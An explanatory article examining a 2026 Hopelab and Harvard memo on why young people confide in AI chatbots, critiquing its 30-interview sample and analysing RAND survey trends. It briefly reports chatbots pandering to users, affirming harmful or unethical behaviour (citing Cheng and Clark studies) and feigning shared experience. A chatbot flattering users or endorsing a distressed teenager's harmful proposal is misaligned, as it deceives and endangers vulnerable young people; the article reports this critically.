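# Why Young People Choose AI Chatbots for Emotional Support: The 2026 Hopelab and Harvard Memo

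## What is the memo, and what can thirty interviews show?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language, using a model trained on large amounts of text. When the polling organization Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in the fall of 2025, 57% had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, and 12% to get emotional support or advice.

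In July 2026 two American organizations, Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving at Harvard, published a short memo about young people who turn to AI chatbots for emotional support. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) draws on researchers' conversations with 30 people aged 14 to 22 in spring 2026. It gives six reasons why some young people take their troubles to a chatbot before, or instead of, a person. Some press coverage described young people in general, but 30 conversations are not enough to support such a description.

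### Who wrote it, and for whom

Hopelab started more than twenty years ago as a research lab exploring a video game for teenagers with cancer, according to *The Relationship Between Young People and Technology* by the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation, one of its funders. It is now an operating foundation, which means its staff run projects rather than only giving grants, and it also invests in companies. Its stated focus is the mental health of Black, Brown and queer young people, and it calls itself "a researcher, investor, and convener". It belongs to the Omidyar Group, the charities and investment firms of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife, Pam. According to the group's *Hopelab*, it works on the overlap between technology and young people's mental health. An investor in that field has some stake in how the public sees it, though the memo recommends no product and ends by calling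 for better-funded human support alongside safer chatbots.

The Center for Digital Thriving is a research center at the Harvard Graduate School of Education. It is part of Project Zero, a long-standing Harvard group that makes teaching tools from research on learning. The 2026 memo resembles the center's *What Teens Are Saying About AI* (2025), in which staff passed on ten observations from their teenage advisers to help adults keep up. Hopelab and the center published the memo themselves, under the heading "Lessons from the Field", rather than in an academic journal. A third organization, In Tandem, which connects young people with institutions that want to work with them, helped set up the group discussions.

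The memo is for parents, educators and policymakers. Hopelab and the Center want these "caring adults" to understand how young people already use chatbots for support, what young people feel chatbots give them that people may not, and where the help falls short. They call their six themes "signals". A large part of the memo, titled "What we wonder", asks open questions about how using chatbots for support might affect young people's development and friendships.

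In June 2024, when far fewer young people used AI, Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving released an earlier report, *Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI*, with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. It drew mainly on a nationally representative survey of 1,274 Americans aged 14 to 22. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran the survey in October and November 2023. About half of the respondents (51%) had used generative AI (programs that produce text, images or sound on request) at least once, and 4% used it daily or almost daily.

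The published list of uses in that survey included getting information, brainstorming, making music and writing code, but not emotional support. That subject came up in a separate survey of 1,545 teenagers aged 13 to 17, which included an open question about one thing adults should know about how teens use AI. Some answered that they used it for comfort or company. One boy wrote that people trust their AIs more "because they don't judge you or make fun of you". In Common Sense Media's *New Report Uncovers Young People’s Patterns of Use, Excitements, and Concerns* (2024), the press release for the report, the Center's co-founder Emily Weinstein singled out these replies as a compelling example of what could be learned from the data. The 2026 memo discusses the same subject at greater length.

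### What counts as a chatbot, and as emotional support

The researchers asked about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their makers built them for any task, from fixing code to planning a meal, and did not design them as a mental health service. Laura Erickson-Schroth, chief medical officer of The Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, stresses this in *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*. She adds that these chatbots often serve as "endpoints rather than pathways" to help from adults or professionals. Makers of companion chatbots, by contrast, design them to act as a friend, a romantic partner or a character. On Character.AI, a well-known example, users talk with invented personas.

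Users do not always observe this distinction. Digital Wellness Lab (2026), a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, studied teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States and describes chatbots as their tools, companions, tutors and advisers. Pollsters also tend to ask about both types of product together. Pew Research Center lists ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples, and the survey behind RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and Meta AI. The memo is narrower, and ChatGPT is the only chatbot that quoted participants name. A national percentage in the memo may therefore include teenagers who confide in a fictional romantic partner, while the quotations come largely from ChatGPT users.

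Emotional support here means comfort, understanding or advice that a person seeks when upset, stressed or lonely, which includes much more than treatment for a mental illness. Hopelab and the Center don't formally define the term, but they open by asking whom the reader turns to for "advice, validation, or connection" when something big or small happens. The accounts they collected range from nerves before a soccer game to a night of feeling empty.

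### The six reasons and the thirty people

The participants who used chatbots for emotional support did not want to burden friends and family. They did not expect a chatbot to judge them or use their secrets against them. Its replies made them feel understood, and it answered immediately at any hour. They also valued its neutral view of quarrels and found its advice more concrete than that of the people around them. Hopelab and the Center do not rank these six reasons, and they indicate how many participants gave each one only with words such as "some", "several" and "repeatedly".

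Nineteen of the 30 participants were high school students from across the United States, who took part in four focus groups. The other 11, aged 14 to 22, gave individual interviews through Dscout, a remote platform for research on how people use products. All the conversations were semi-structured, which means that the researcher starts from a set of topics but can follow up on whatever a participant brings up. The total of 30 on the memo's opening page includes the 19 focus group members. The methods note is easy to misread on this point because it first gives the total for focus groups and interviews, and then introduces the four focus groups with the word "additionally".

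The researchers picked the 11 interviewees because they had reported using AI for emotional support. The focus groups did not require this, so the participants who did not use chatbots this way must have been among the 19 students in those groups. Some of the 30 participants were "adamantly opposed" to the practice, while others described it as a regular part of how they cope. The memo lists reasons for using chatbots this way but has no similar list of reasons for refusing. Doubts appear only as cautions within the six themes, so readers learn much more about why people start than about why others never do.

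Most of the accounts that the memo attributes to a particular speaker also come from the older participants. Fifteen come from young adults, the memo's term for people aged 18 to 22, and only four come from teenagers under 18. High school students are seldom older than 18, so most of those 15 accounts presumably come from the 11 interviews. The memo identifies speakers only by labels such as "white nonbinary young adult", without names or pseudonyms, and five labels cover all 15 accounts. As few as six people could have given them. There is therefore less evidence about teenagers than a reader might expect from 30 interviews, though the accounts are no less believable.

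### What thirty conversations can establish

The memo reports a qualitative study, which collects people's accounts in their own words to find reasons and meanings, not to measure how common they are. One credible account is enough to show that a reason exists. One participant described turning to a chatbot out of respect for a friend who, after a breakup, could no longer bear to hear about other people's conflicts. Adults who assume that teenagers use chatbots out of laziness or addiction can learn from this account that consideration for a friend is sometimes the reason. In a personal response published by Hopelab, Tanvi Kale recognized the habit and described wanting someone to acknowledge a feeling before trying to fix it. Kale's response adds another case, although Hopelab chose to publish it.

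Open conversation also turns up things that a questionnaire misses. In the 2023 survey, for example, comfort and company were not on the published list of uses and came up only when teenagers could write whatever they liked. The 2024 report, which had 1,545 respondents, includes a footnote saying that such replies were shared for "thematic insights rather than any suggestion of prevalence". The 2026 memo is based on 30 interviews and has no equivalent footnote.

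Interviews held in a single spring cannot show a rise. That requires asking comparable people the same question at two times, as RAND did when it measured an increase from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year among people aged 12 to 21. Claims of harm also need a comparison. One participant became irritated with friends who were slow to reply and blamed this on being used to a chatbot that always answered instantly. The participant may be right, but cannot know how patient they would have been without ChatGPT, and the researchers had no similar group of non-users for comparison.

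A small sample can also miss reasons. Suppose that 10% of young people who use chatbots for emotional support have a particular reason for it. A user picked at random has a 0.9 chance of lacking that reason, so the chance that 30 randomly picked users all lack it is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. With 11 users, it is 0.9<sup>11</sup>, or about 31%. The same calculation for other shares gives these results:

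| Share of users who have the reason | Chance that 30 random users all lack it | Chance that 11 random users all lack it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 57% |
| 10% | 4% | 31% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 30% | less than 0.01% | 2% |

The memo's case falls somewhere between the two columns, because all 11 interviewees were users and an unknown number of the 19 students were. A reason shared by a third of users would probably have come up, but one shared by only one user in twenty could easily have gone unmentioned, especially if it was embarrassing and the person who had it was in a focus group with other students.

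Estimating a percentage from the interviews is harder still. If 3 of 30 randomly chosen users gave a certain reason, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all users would be about 2% to 27%. That range is too wide to show whether the reason is rare or common.

This arithmetic assumes random selection, in which every user has the same chance of being chosen. Hopelab and the Center instead deliberately included more LGBTQ+ young people and young people of color than their share of the population. This was sensible because they wanted to find reasons for using chatbots, which doesn't require a random sample. One Black participant turned to ChatGPT about microaggressions (small everyday slights) that a white best friend could not relate to, and the interviewers might never have heard that account from a mostly white sample. But including more people from these groups probably also makes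 such reasons more prominent in the memo than they are among all young users.

In a large survey, statisticians correct for oversampling by giving each member of the oversampled group less weight in the totals. This makes the estimates less precise. The 2023 survey of 1,274 respondents had a margin of error of 5.9 percentage points, compared with about 2.7 for a simple random sample of that size. The memo is based on 30 interviews and gives no counts, so there are no totals to weight.

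Students recruited through an organization like In Tandem are probably also more used than most to telling adults what they think. According to RAND, most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice have told nobody about it. Those who most want to keep it private seem the least likely to sign up for an interview, and their reasons for using chatbots may differ from those of people who are happy to talk.

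### From the memo to the headlines

The claim is stronger in the memo's title than in its body, and stronger still on Hopelab's web page. In the body, some young people choose AI "before, or sometimes instead of," humans. The title keeps only "Instead of Humans", although "told us" still ties the claim to the people in the study. On its web page for the memo, Hopelab writes that young people are afraid of being a burden, "making AI an ideal line of support for them". That sentence omits "some", and nothing in the memo supports "ideal".

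Journalists then described the practice as a growing trend. MindSite News' *More Teens Are Turning to AI for Emotional Support* said that adolescents and young adults are "increasingly turning to AI chatbots" instead of the people in their lives, and that for "a growing number" chatbots have become a primary source of guidance. KTVU's *Why more young adults are turning to AI for emotional support* also reported a growing number, but it stayed closer to the memo in saying that young people go to chatbots "before turning to a friend, family, or professional".

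Growth is quite likely real, given RAND's two surveys, but the interviews are not evidence for it. The memo may have contributed to the mistake. Its opening summary of other people's research states that AI is becoming "increasingly integrated into young people's lives", then lists survey figures, none of which compares two dates. MindSite News did report the sample size, the oversampling, and that some participants flatly rejected the idea.

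The coverage also made it unclear who had found what. MindSite News wrote that "researchers found" chatbots more likely than humans to affirm unethical, harmful or illegal behavior. That finding comes from a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which Hopelab and the Center cite. Interviews with thirty people about their own lives could not have shown it. MindSite News also cited a survey by a group called The Rithm Project, which found that nearly half of teens who use AI for emotional support turn to it more often than to people. In the same sentence, it added that "some described growing impatient with actual friends as a result". The memo contains one such description, from a young adult who had no part in that finding. The memo also reports that "some young people" appear to assume their chats are private, but MindSite News changed "some" to "many".

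The first two parts of the memo keep its two kinds of evidence apart. "What we know so far" covers published surveys and includes every national percentage about how many young people use chatbots. "What we heard" covers the interviews, which are the source of the six reasons, the complaint that chatbots pander to their users, and the belief that a deleted log is gone. The third part, "What we wonder", puts quotations next to findings from elsewhere, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The claim that most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody comes from outside surveys, as does the figure that over two-thirds of those who took mental health concerns to AI found it helpful. The finding that every chatbot tested endorsed at least one harmful proposal from a distressed teenager comes from a 2025 study by Clark. The strength of each outside finding depends on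 its own methods, not on the limits of the 30-person sample.

Hopelab and the Center held these conversations while designing a larger survey with young people's help. Interviews and focus groups had also shaped the questions for their 2023 survey. A new national survey with a large sample could measure how common each of the six reasons is among young people. Neither organization appears to have published such a survey by early December 2026, so there are no percentages yet for the six reasons. Hopelab's page about the memo did not mention a new survey on November 29.

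## What six reasons did the young people give?

Many participants who explained why they took a problem to a chatbot also mentioned a person they could have talked to instead. One had a friend who was getting over a breakup, another had a best friend who treated worries as a joke, and a boy facing a stressful soccer game could have talked to his father. Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving sort the participants' reasons into six themes. The themes overlap. For example, someone who is awake at 4 a.m. and afraid of bothering a friend has two reasons to use a chatbot.

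### Not wanting to burden others

One young adult woman takes mental health problems to AI because "you don't want to trauma dump all over your friends, obviously". Trauma dumping is slang for unloading painful experiences on someone who has not agreed to hear them. She added that some things are best dealt with on your own, so she seems to see talking to a chatbot as coping alone rather than asking for help. Several others worried that their low moods might burden friends and relatives who already had troubles.

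One nonbinary young adult had been telling a friend about conflicts with a partner when the friend went through a breakup. It was so painful that the friend no longer wanted to hear about anyone's conflicts, so the participant turned to ChatGPT "out of respect for them". A chatbot would not be upset by the subject or tire of it, so the participant could keep talking about the partner without hurting the friend or having to find a new confidant during a bad time.

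### No judgment, and no secrets used against you

A Black teenage girl said she asks chatbots, rather than people, questions about her body because she doesn't feel judged when "it's just me and a chatbot."

Two young adults worried more that someone might later use what they shared against them. One, a Black woman who finds it hard to trust others, feels comfortable telling a chatbot "literally anything" because it is not a person who could turn her business against her. The other, who is white and nonbinary, described "pretty severe trust issues" and finds some subjects very difficult to raise without an assurance that nobody will use them as a weapon. This participant also believed that deleting a ChatGPT log puts it out of reach, which depends on how the company handles deleted logs.

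Friends do sometimes pass things on. *Generation Isolation 2025* (2025) is a yearly survey of young people's free time from OnSide, a charity that supports a network of youth centers. The polling company YouGov questioned 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 in England in August and September 2025. In the past year, 22% had found out that a friend talked about them behind their back online, and 8% said a private message or chat of theirs had been shared without their permission.

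Participants who feared judgment had less reason to avoid people than those who feared betrayal. In Scientific American, one of the researchers describes experiments in which people keeping a negative secret predicted how a listener would react. Some then told a friend or relative, who judged them less harshly than they had expected. The same was true of romantic partners. People about to confess think mostly of the bad thing they did, while the listener also notices their honesty. But a friend who reacts kindly can still tell others the secret later.

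### Feeling understood

One young Black woman talked to ChatGPT about times when someone was "microaggressive" toward her, because her best friend at the time was white and, she said, "would not understand that at all". Another young Black woman said that with AI, "I don't have to hide anything". Her best friend sometimes took her concerns as a joke. She never knew how the friend would react, and was glad she had not told her everything.

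In these two accounts, one friend had no similar experience to draw on, and the other did not take the matter seriously. Users can at least expect a chatbot to treat the problem as real and answer at length. Some chatbots also keep details from earlier conversations, so users do not have to explain everything again.

A young Latino man preferred chatbots to therapy. He found therapists empathetic but thought they might not have been through the same situation, whereas ChatGPT replied as though it had. "It's as if it was there with you," he said, and he felt that it could tell what he hoped to hear. ChatGPT had no such experience, but a language model can produce this kind of reply because its training text contains many people's accounts of their own lives. A therapist who hasn't shared a client's experience can honestly offer only sympathy. The man's "as if" suggests he knew that ChatGPT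 hadn't shared his experience but still found its replies more comforting.

Hopelab and the Center consider affirming language like this an important form of support. Kale had turned to AI for the same kind of acknowledgment without believing that a chatbot understood her. People can apparently get some relief from sympathetic words even if they don't believe the chatbot feels sympathy.

### An answer at any hour

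One young Black woman asked a chatbot at about four in the morning for the best way to manage stress. The people in her life were asleep, according to Hopelab's web page about the memo. The chatbot suggested the 5-4-3-2-1 technique, in which a person names five things they can see, four they can touch, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. The exercise, which appears in many mental health guides, is meant to shift attention from anxious thoughts to the surroundings.

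A young Latinx man turned to ChatGPT one night when he felt "really empty" and without a purpose. He had nobody to talk to, and he doesn't talk to many people nowadays. The woman could have called a friend in the morning, but waiting until then would not have given him someone to talk to.

A third young adult had people to contact but now tries ChatGPT first, because a friend's reply can take "two to three days", which is too long to wait in a hard time. In the OnSide survey, 31% of young people said that a friend had read a message of theirs in the past year without answering it, and 21% said that a friend had stopped replying altogether.

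Fast replies also led to one of the clearest complaints in the memo. A multiracial nonbinary young adult said that constant, instant availability "wasn't good for me" and described becoming "really irritated when my friends wouldn't respond fast". The participant whose friend had gone through the breakup has the same label and may be the same person. If so, this person started using a chatbot out of consideration for one friend and then became less patient with others.

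### A neutral view of a conflict

After an argument, one young woman asks ChatGPT whether she is in the wrong and which side makes more sense. The people around her might be "a little biased" in her favor, while ChatGPT has little information about her or the other person. She described asking it as a way to reflect on her own behavior.

This reason differs from the others because she wanted an impartial opinion rather than comfort. Her friends would probably have comforted her, but their loyalty made their opinion less useful. A chatbot isn't friends with either side of the quarrel, but it hears only her account, so its judgment could still be unfair.

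The young woman consulted ChatGPT because her friends agreed with her too readily, but a Black teenage girl doubted that chatbots are independent at all. She said AI picks up the user's tone and "tries to pander to what it thinks you want to hear". She asked why anyone with something that always agrees with them would talk to somebody who might not.

Some young people use chatbots to understand the other side of an argument. *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond* (Figueroa, 2026) describes teenagers who ask AI to help them see a friend's or parent's point of view, which keeps arguments from escalating. Figueroa, a doctor who studies technology and young people's mental health, bases this on a series of interviews at Stanford University and Hopelab. The memo also includes participants whom chatbots helped talk to other people, such as by planning a hard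 conversation at work or writing to a friend who was in mourning.

### Detailed, practical advice

A teenage boy had a high-stakes soccer game coming up, and his team's best player was injured. His father told him to focus on the game. The boy already wanted to, but he didn't know how. He asked a chatbot how to think only about the game, and it gave him steps for calming down and relaxing, which he said "really did help".

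A Black teenage girl had a similar complaint about her parents. They would tell her to go outside, which she called "a quick Band-Aid", when she wanted to discuss the problem in depth. Parents may give short answers because they are busy, or because they think a walk would help more than a long discussion. They may sometimes be right. But a teenager who wants to know how to do something gets more advice from a chatbot, which can produce ten suggestions in a few seconds and expand on any of them.

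One white nonbinary young adult was estranged from their family and had no parent to ask for advice. They had few adults to look up to, and their friends were all their own age. A chatbot could at least draw on what older people have written about jobs, money and relationships, which those friends may have little experience with.

Some young people who praised the advice also said it lacked warmth. A young Black woman called it "fantastic" because ChatGPT has coping techniques and resources to draw on, but she said it did not have "the humanly affection part". A white nonbinary young adult thought ChatGPT was much more thorough than people but much worse at "emotional warmth, honesty, and closeness". This participant said that sometimes the point is "being close to somebody for half an hour" rather than working through a problem.

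### When nobody was there, and when somebody was

Of the 19 accounts that the memo attributes to a particular speaker, 16 mainly give a reason for using a chatbot. The other three are the reservations about slow-replying friends, pandering and human closeness. The 16 accounts can be sorted by whether the speaker had another person to turn to:

| Who else was there? | Accounts | Situations |
|---|---|---|
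| Nobody | 3 | Stress at 4 a.m.; the night of feeling empty; estrangement from family |
| Someone who could not help just then, or could not relate | 3 | The friend after a breakup; the white best friend; people who take days to reply |
| Someone whose response disappointed | 4 | The friend who made a joke of things; the parents' "Band-Aid"; the soccer player's father; the therapist |
| Someone the speaker preferred not to tell or ask | 5 | Fear of trauma dumping; questions about the body; two people who find it hard to trust; friends too loyal to be neutral |
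| Unclear | 1 | A general comparison of ChatGPT's advice with people's |

These counts cover only the quotations the memo selected, but a lack of people to talk to explains few of them. A friend who was awake could have helped the woman who was stressed at 4 a.m., and a trusted older adult could have advised the young person estranged from their family. Having more people to talk to would have done little for the five speakers in the fourth row, because they valued a chatbot for not being one of the people in their lives.

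The four disappointed speakers, by contrast, had asked someone, or had someone they could ask, and wanted a better response. A father can learn to suggest a breathing exercise, and a friend can learn not to laugh. It's harder to say what would have satisfied the man who preferred ChatGPT to therapy, because part of the appeal was a pretense of shared experience that a good therapist would avoid. A survey by Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation links chatbot use to barriers to care, but such barriers cannot explain his choice.

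Figueroa describes a 15-year-old boy who had begun asking ChatGPT about health symptoms, though he had an adult willing to help. Without ChatGPT, he said, he would probably have asked his mother, because "I used to ask her everything", or perhaps a professional. In Figueroa's account, he had no complaint about her. The teenagers Figueroa interviewed generally saw AI as more available, more private and often better at advice than people, which matches three of the memo's six reasons. Figueroa is a fellow of Hopelab, so the interviews are not entirely independent of the memo. The teenagers also feared that they, or lonelier people their age, would come to depend on AI. One pointed out that if the servers shut down, "we are just out of luck".

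### Does confiding burden friends as much as young people fear?

Young people who don't want to burden others think they would be a burden, and psychologists can test whether such beliefs are correct. KRDO, a Colorado television station, reported on a survey of young people in which 57% of those from low-income households and 42% of those from high-income households felt like a burden to others.

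Zhao and Epley (2022), in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, compared how people asking for help expect helpers to feel with how helpers actually feel. They ran six experiments with 2,118 participants in the United States. In one, visitors to a botanical garden could have a free instant photo if they asked somebody else to take it. Some asked a stranger, and others asked the person they had come with, usually a partner or friend. Before asking, they rated from 0 to 10 how inconvenienced and annoyed the helper would feel, and the helpers rated their own feelings afterwards. In another experiment, 198 people recalled a request from their own lives, half as the person who asked and half as the helper.

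| Request | Inconvenience that askers expected or assumed | Inconvenience that helpers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Photo, taken by a stranger | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Photo, taken by a companion | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Real requests that people remembered | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Askers greatly overestimated how much trouble it was for helpers to take a photograph, even when the helper was someone close to them. Helpers reported more inconvenience for remembered requests, which took moderate effort, and askers estimated it almost correctly. The remaining gap is small enough that chance could plausibly explain it. But askers still underestimated how good helping felt. They rated their helpers' mood at 6.5 out of 10, while people who remembered helping rated their own mood at 7.6.

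People had agreed to almost all the remembered requests, so we can learn little from this comparison about friends who would rather have refused. The participants were also adults, and most of the favors were practical. Kardas (2018) studied something closer to confiding by having people discuss deep personal questions. They expected more awkwardness than they felt, partly because they underestimated how much the other person would care about what they revealed. Kardas adds that people may judge friends and family more accurately because those people have already shown that they care. This fits the botanical garden results, where askers misjudged their companions less than they misjudged strangers. A teenager's fear of burdening a best friend is therefore probably less exaggerated than these experiments with strangers would suggest.

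To learn how confiding burdens the listener, researchers have to question the listener too. For *The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination*, Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) questioned both friends in 172 pairs of close friends at an American university, whose average age was 19. One friend in each pair described their most stressful current problem that didn't involve the other, and the two talked about it for eight minutes. The researchers told 82 pairs to talk as they normally would and 90 to co-ruminate, which means going over a problem repeatedly and focusing on its causes, its consequences and the bad feelings around it.

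Co-rumination, or going over a problem repeatedly with a friend, left people more stressed and upset. The average rating rose from 1.9 to 2.6, a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings varied). Listeners were less stressed than the friends whose problem it was. They also felt more understood and cared for by those friends after co-ruminating than after talking normally. Every pair in the experiment discussed a problem, so the results can't show whether an ordinary talk is more stressful than no talk. The talks also lasted only eight minutes, so the results may not apply to supporting a friend through a bad semester.

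How the listener takes part also seems to matter. In *It takes two to co-ruminate* (2025), pairs of friends watched a recording of their own eight-minute conversation and rated, every 30 seconds, how much they had been dwelling on the problem. When both friends got stuck on it together, they found each other more responsive and thought the problem was closer to being solved. The benefits were fewer when only the person with the problem was stuck. A friend who joins in may therefore get more out of the conversation than one who only listens.

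The evidence over longer periods is mixed. Hopelab and the Center raise the question when discussing the participant whose friend had gone through a breakup. They cite *More benefits than costs* (Bernasco and colleagues, 2026), a study that surveyed 510 Dutch adolescents four times about their closest friendship and their symptoms of depression. The adolescents were in two groups, with average ages of about 12 and 18.

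Adolescents who co-ruminated more than others had more depressive symptoms and also better friendships. But a depressed teenager has more to talk about, so comparing different people can't show that the talking did harm. Bernasco and colleagues therefore also compared each adolescent with themselves at other times. When adolescents co-ruminated more than they usually did, their friendship was better than usual and they were no more depressed.

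Hopelab and the Center's conclusion that talking through problems "can strengthen friendship" goes further than the study supports. More co-rumination at one time did not predict a better friendship later, so friends may talk more about their problems during periods when they are close. The study also tests the burden on a listener only indirectly, because the adolescents reported their own mood regardless of whether they had mostly been talking or mostly listening.

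Earlier research did find drawbacks. *Modeling Heterogeneity in the Simultaneous Emotional Costs and Social Benefits of Co-Rumination* sums it up as a trade-off, in which co-rumination goes with more anxiety and depression but also closer relationships. Few of those studies questioned the same people repeatedly, so most could not make the comparison that Bernasco and colleagues made. Some of the harm may fall on the listener. Tudder and colleagues cite research in which listeners became distressed as if the problem were their own, which could help explain why symptoms of anxiety and depression sometimes spread between friends.

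Some problems would burden anyone who tried to help. The young adults interviewed for *Friendship and self-harm* had each supported a friend who self-harmed during adolescence. They remembered shock, guilt and anger, and one said it was "quite hard to deal with". They needed support themselves but seldom got it. *Adolescent Young Carers Who Provide Help and Support to Friends* covers teenagers who look after someone with an illness, disability or mental health problem. Those who cared for a friend had less support from professionals and the people around them than those who cared for a relative. They may have told nobody because they did not trust adults or were afraid of betraying the friend.

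For everyday worries, young people probably overestimate how much they burden a friend and underestimate how much the friend wants to help. The fear of being a burden is more accurate when a problem is severe or lasts for months, especially if the friend is the only one who knows. The friend who had just gone through a breakup had said no, and research on average listeners is no reason to overrule that. As far as her account shows, the woman who "obviously" would not trauma dump had not asked her friends whether they minded.

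### Do the same reasons appear in a large survey?

OnSide's survey of 5,035 young people in England offers a partial check. In it, 39% had turned to AI for advice, company or support, and YouGov asked users why they did this instead of talking to someone. They could choose more than one answer. About half of the memo's reasons have a rough equivalent in the published list:

| Reason in the memo | Nearest answers in OnSide's survey |
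|---|---|
| Not burdening others | Not wanting to burden others, 10% |
| No judgment, and no secrets used against you | Anonymity, 13%; feeling embarrassed or awkward talking to an adult, 9%; trusting AI more than a real person, 6% |
| Feeling understood | None |
| Instant, constant availability | It's quicker, 51%; not having anyone else to talk to, 6% |
| A neutral view of a conflict | None |
| Detailed, practical advice | None |

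Another 19% said that AI was easier than talking to a real person, which could fit in several rows. Curiosity and fun came next after speed, at 35% each, but neither is among the memo's six reasons. Hopelab and the Center were asking about emotional support, and few people would say they seek that for fun.

OnSide's percentages are hard to apply to emotional support because it counted help with schoolwork as support, and 59% of users had asked for that. Only 15% had asked for help with feelings such as sadness, stress or loneliness, 14% for advice about friendships and 11% for advice about mental health. Students who want help with an essay have little reason to say they don't want to burden others. 10% of users gave that reason, but OnSide does not report reasons separately for each use. Among the 15% who asked about their feelings, the share who gave it could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds.

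Still, as in the memo's accounts, most young people in England who ask a chatbot seem to have someone else they could ask. In the survey, only 6% of users turned to AI because they had nobody else, and 93% of all the young people named a parent or carer as an adult they could trust and talk to. Also, 6% of users gave trusting AI more than a real person as a reason for choosing it. OnSide's foreword goes too far in stating that just 6% of young people trust AI more, because YouGov's question did not measure that.

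The survey's list of reasons did not include feeling understood, but another question touched on it. Among the 34% of young people who reported high or very high loneliness, 27% said one cause was feeling misunderstood by the people around them, and 15% said they did not have enough trusted people to talk to.

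## How common is this, and is it growing?

RAND, an American research organization, appears to be the only group that has surveyed a national sample of young people about this twice. Among people aged 12 to 21, the share who had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from 13.1% in early 2025 to 19.2% that November. This is fairly good evidence that more young Americans have tried it, but much weaker evidence that they have come to rely on it, because the share who ask at least once a month hardly changed.

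### RAND's two surveys

McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 young people for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* in February and March 2025, about half of the 2,125 they contacted. They asked whether respondents had ever used generative AI, and whether they had sought advice or help from it when feeling sad, angry or nervous. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* in November 2025 and received answers from 1,009 of the 1,727 people they invited.

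The researchers call this "mental health advice", but they asked about it in words a 12-year-old could follow and did not ask about diagnoses. So the boy in the memo who wanted to calm down before a soccer game would count.

The rise is 6.1 percentage points, or about 47% of the earlier figure. RAND's press release gives it as "more than 40%". Powell (2026) put it at 60% in the Harvard Gazette article *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*. The researchers often round their results to one in eight and one in five, and Powell probably got 60% by comparing those fractions. Powell also gave the number of participants as 1,727, but that is how many people the researchers invited.

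Some of the difference between the two surveys could be due to chance. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 2.0 points for the first survey and 2.4 for the second. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares of those two margins, a little over 3 points, so the true rise could be from about 3 to 9 points.

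Weighting widens the margin of error. Only 147 people in the first survey were aged 18 to 21, but they represented 37% of the population, so each of their answers was weighted heavily. Accounting for the age weights in both surveys raises the margin to nearly 4 points, and the other weights probably add a little more. The margin would have to be about 6 points for chance to plausibly explain the whole rise.

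The surveys were eight or nine months apart. RAND's press release says the first took place "a year earlier", and the second paper dates it to 2024, but the first paper says it ran in February and March 2025. If the rise is real, it was faster than RAND reported.

### Did the question and the panel stay the same?

The second survey differed from the first in several ways:

| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
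|---|---|---|
| Technology in the question | Generative AI | AI chatbots |
| Examples given | ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI | The same three, plus Character.AI and Meta AI |
| Feelings named | Sad, angry or nervous | Sad, angry, nervous or stressed |
| Source of respondents | RAND's American Life Panel and Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | American Life Panel only |
| Weight given to ages 12 to 14 | 30% | 20% |

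McBain and colleagues acknowledge that the wording was "slightly different", but adding "stressed" could matter more than that suggests. Stress over exams or work is common, and a student who had asked ChatGPT only about that might have answered no in March and yes in November. The extra examples could also have reminded some people of conversations they would not otherwise have counted. Nobody asked the same people both versions of the question, so the size of these effects is unknown. The change of panel could also have moved the result in either direction.

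The effect of the age weights is easier to estimate. Ages 12 to 14 are three of the ten years the survey covers, so that group should be roughly 30% of the total, as it was in the first survey. It is also the group least likely to ask a chatbot for this kind of advice. In the second survey, 23 of 229 people aged 12 to 14 had done so (10%), compared with 83 of 448 aged 15 to 17 (19%) and 78 of 315 aged 18 to 21 (25%). Applying the first survey's age weights to the second lowers the second's total by about one point, which leaves a rise of about five points. Some of that rise may come from the new wording.

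### More people have tried it, but regular use looks flat

In the first survey, 65.5% of those who had asked for mental health advice did so at least monthly. In the second, only 42.8% did. Multiplying these by the share of young people who had ever asked gives a different picture of the trend:

| Share of all people aged 12 to 21 | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at least monthly | 8.6% | 8.2% |
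| Have asked, but less often than monthly | 4.5% | 11.0% |
| Have ever asked | 13.1% | 19.2% |

The entire increase comes from people who rarely use chatbots for emotional support. There is no sign of a change in monthly use, though the samples are too small to rule out a shift of two or three percentage points.

The question's wording may be part of the reason. "Ever" includes anyone who tried a chatbot only once, so the total tends to grow even if nobody uses chatbots more often. The word "stressed" may also have brought in people with a single minor worry. In November, 5.8% of users asked for advice daily or almost daily, or about 1% of all people aged 12 to 21. RAND's surveys therefore don't support MindSite News's claim that a growing number of young people rely mainly on chatbots for guidance.

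The rise was mostly among those under 18. The published percentages imply that the share among people aged 12 to 17 roughly doubled, from about 8% to about 16%, and it still nearly doubled after correcting for the smaller weight of the youngest group. Among people aged 18 to 21, the share went from 22.2% to 24.1%, a small change given that the first figure came from 147 people and has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. Most of the memo's quotations come from young adults, and RAND has not clearly shown that their use is rising.

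### What users thought of the advice, and whom they told

In the November survey, 91.7% of users said the advice was helpful, but most chose only "somewhat helpful" (66.7% of users) rather than "very helpful" (25.0%). The total in the first survey was almost the same, at 92.7%.

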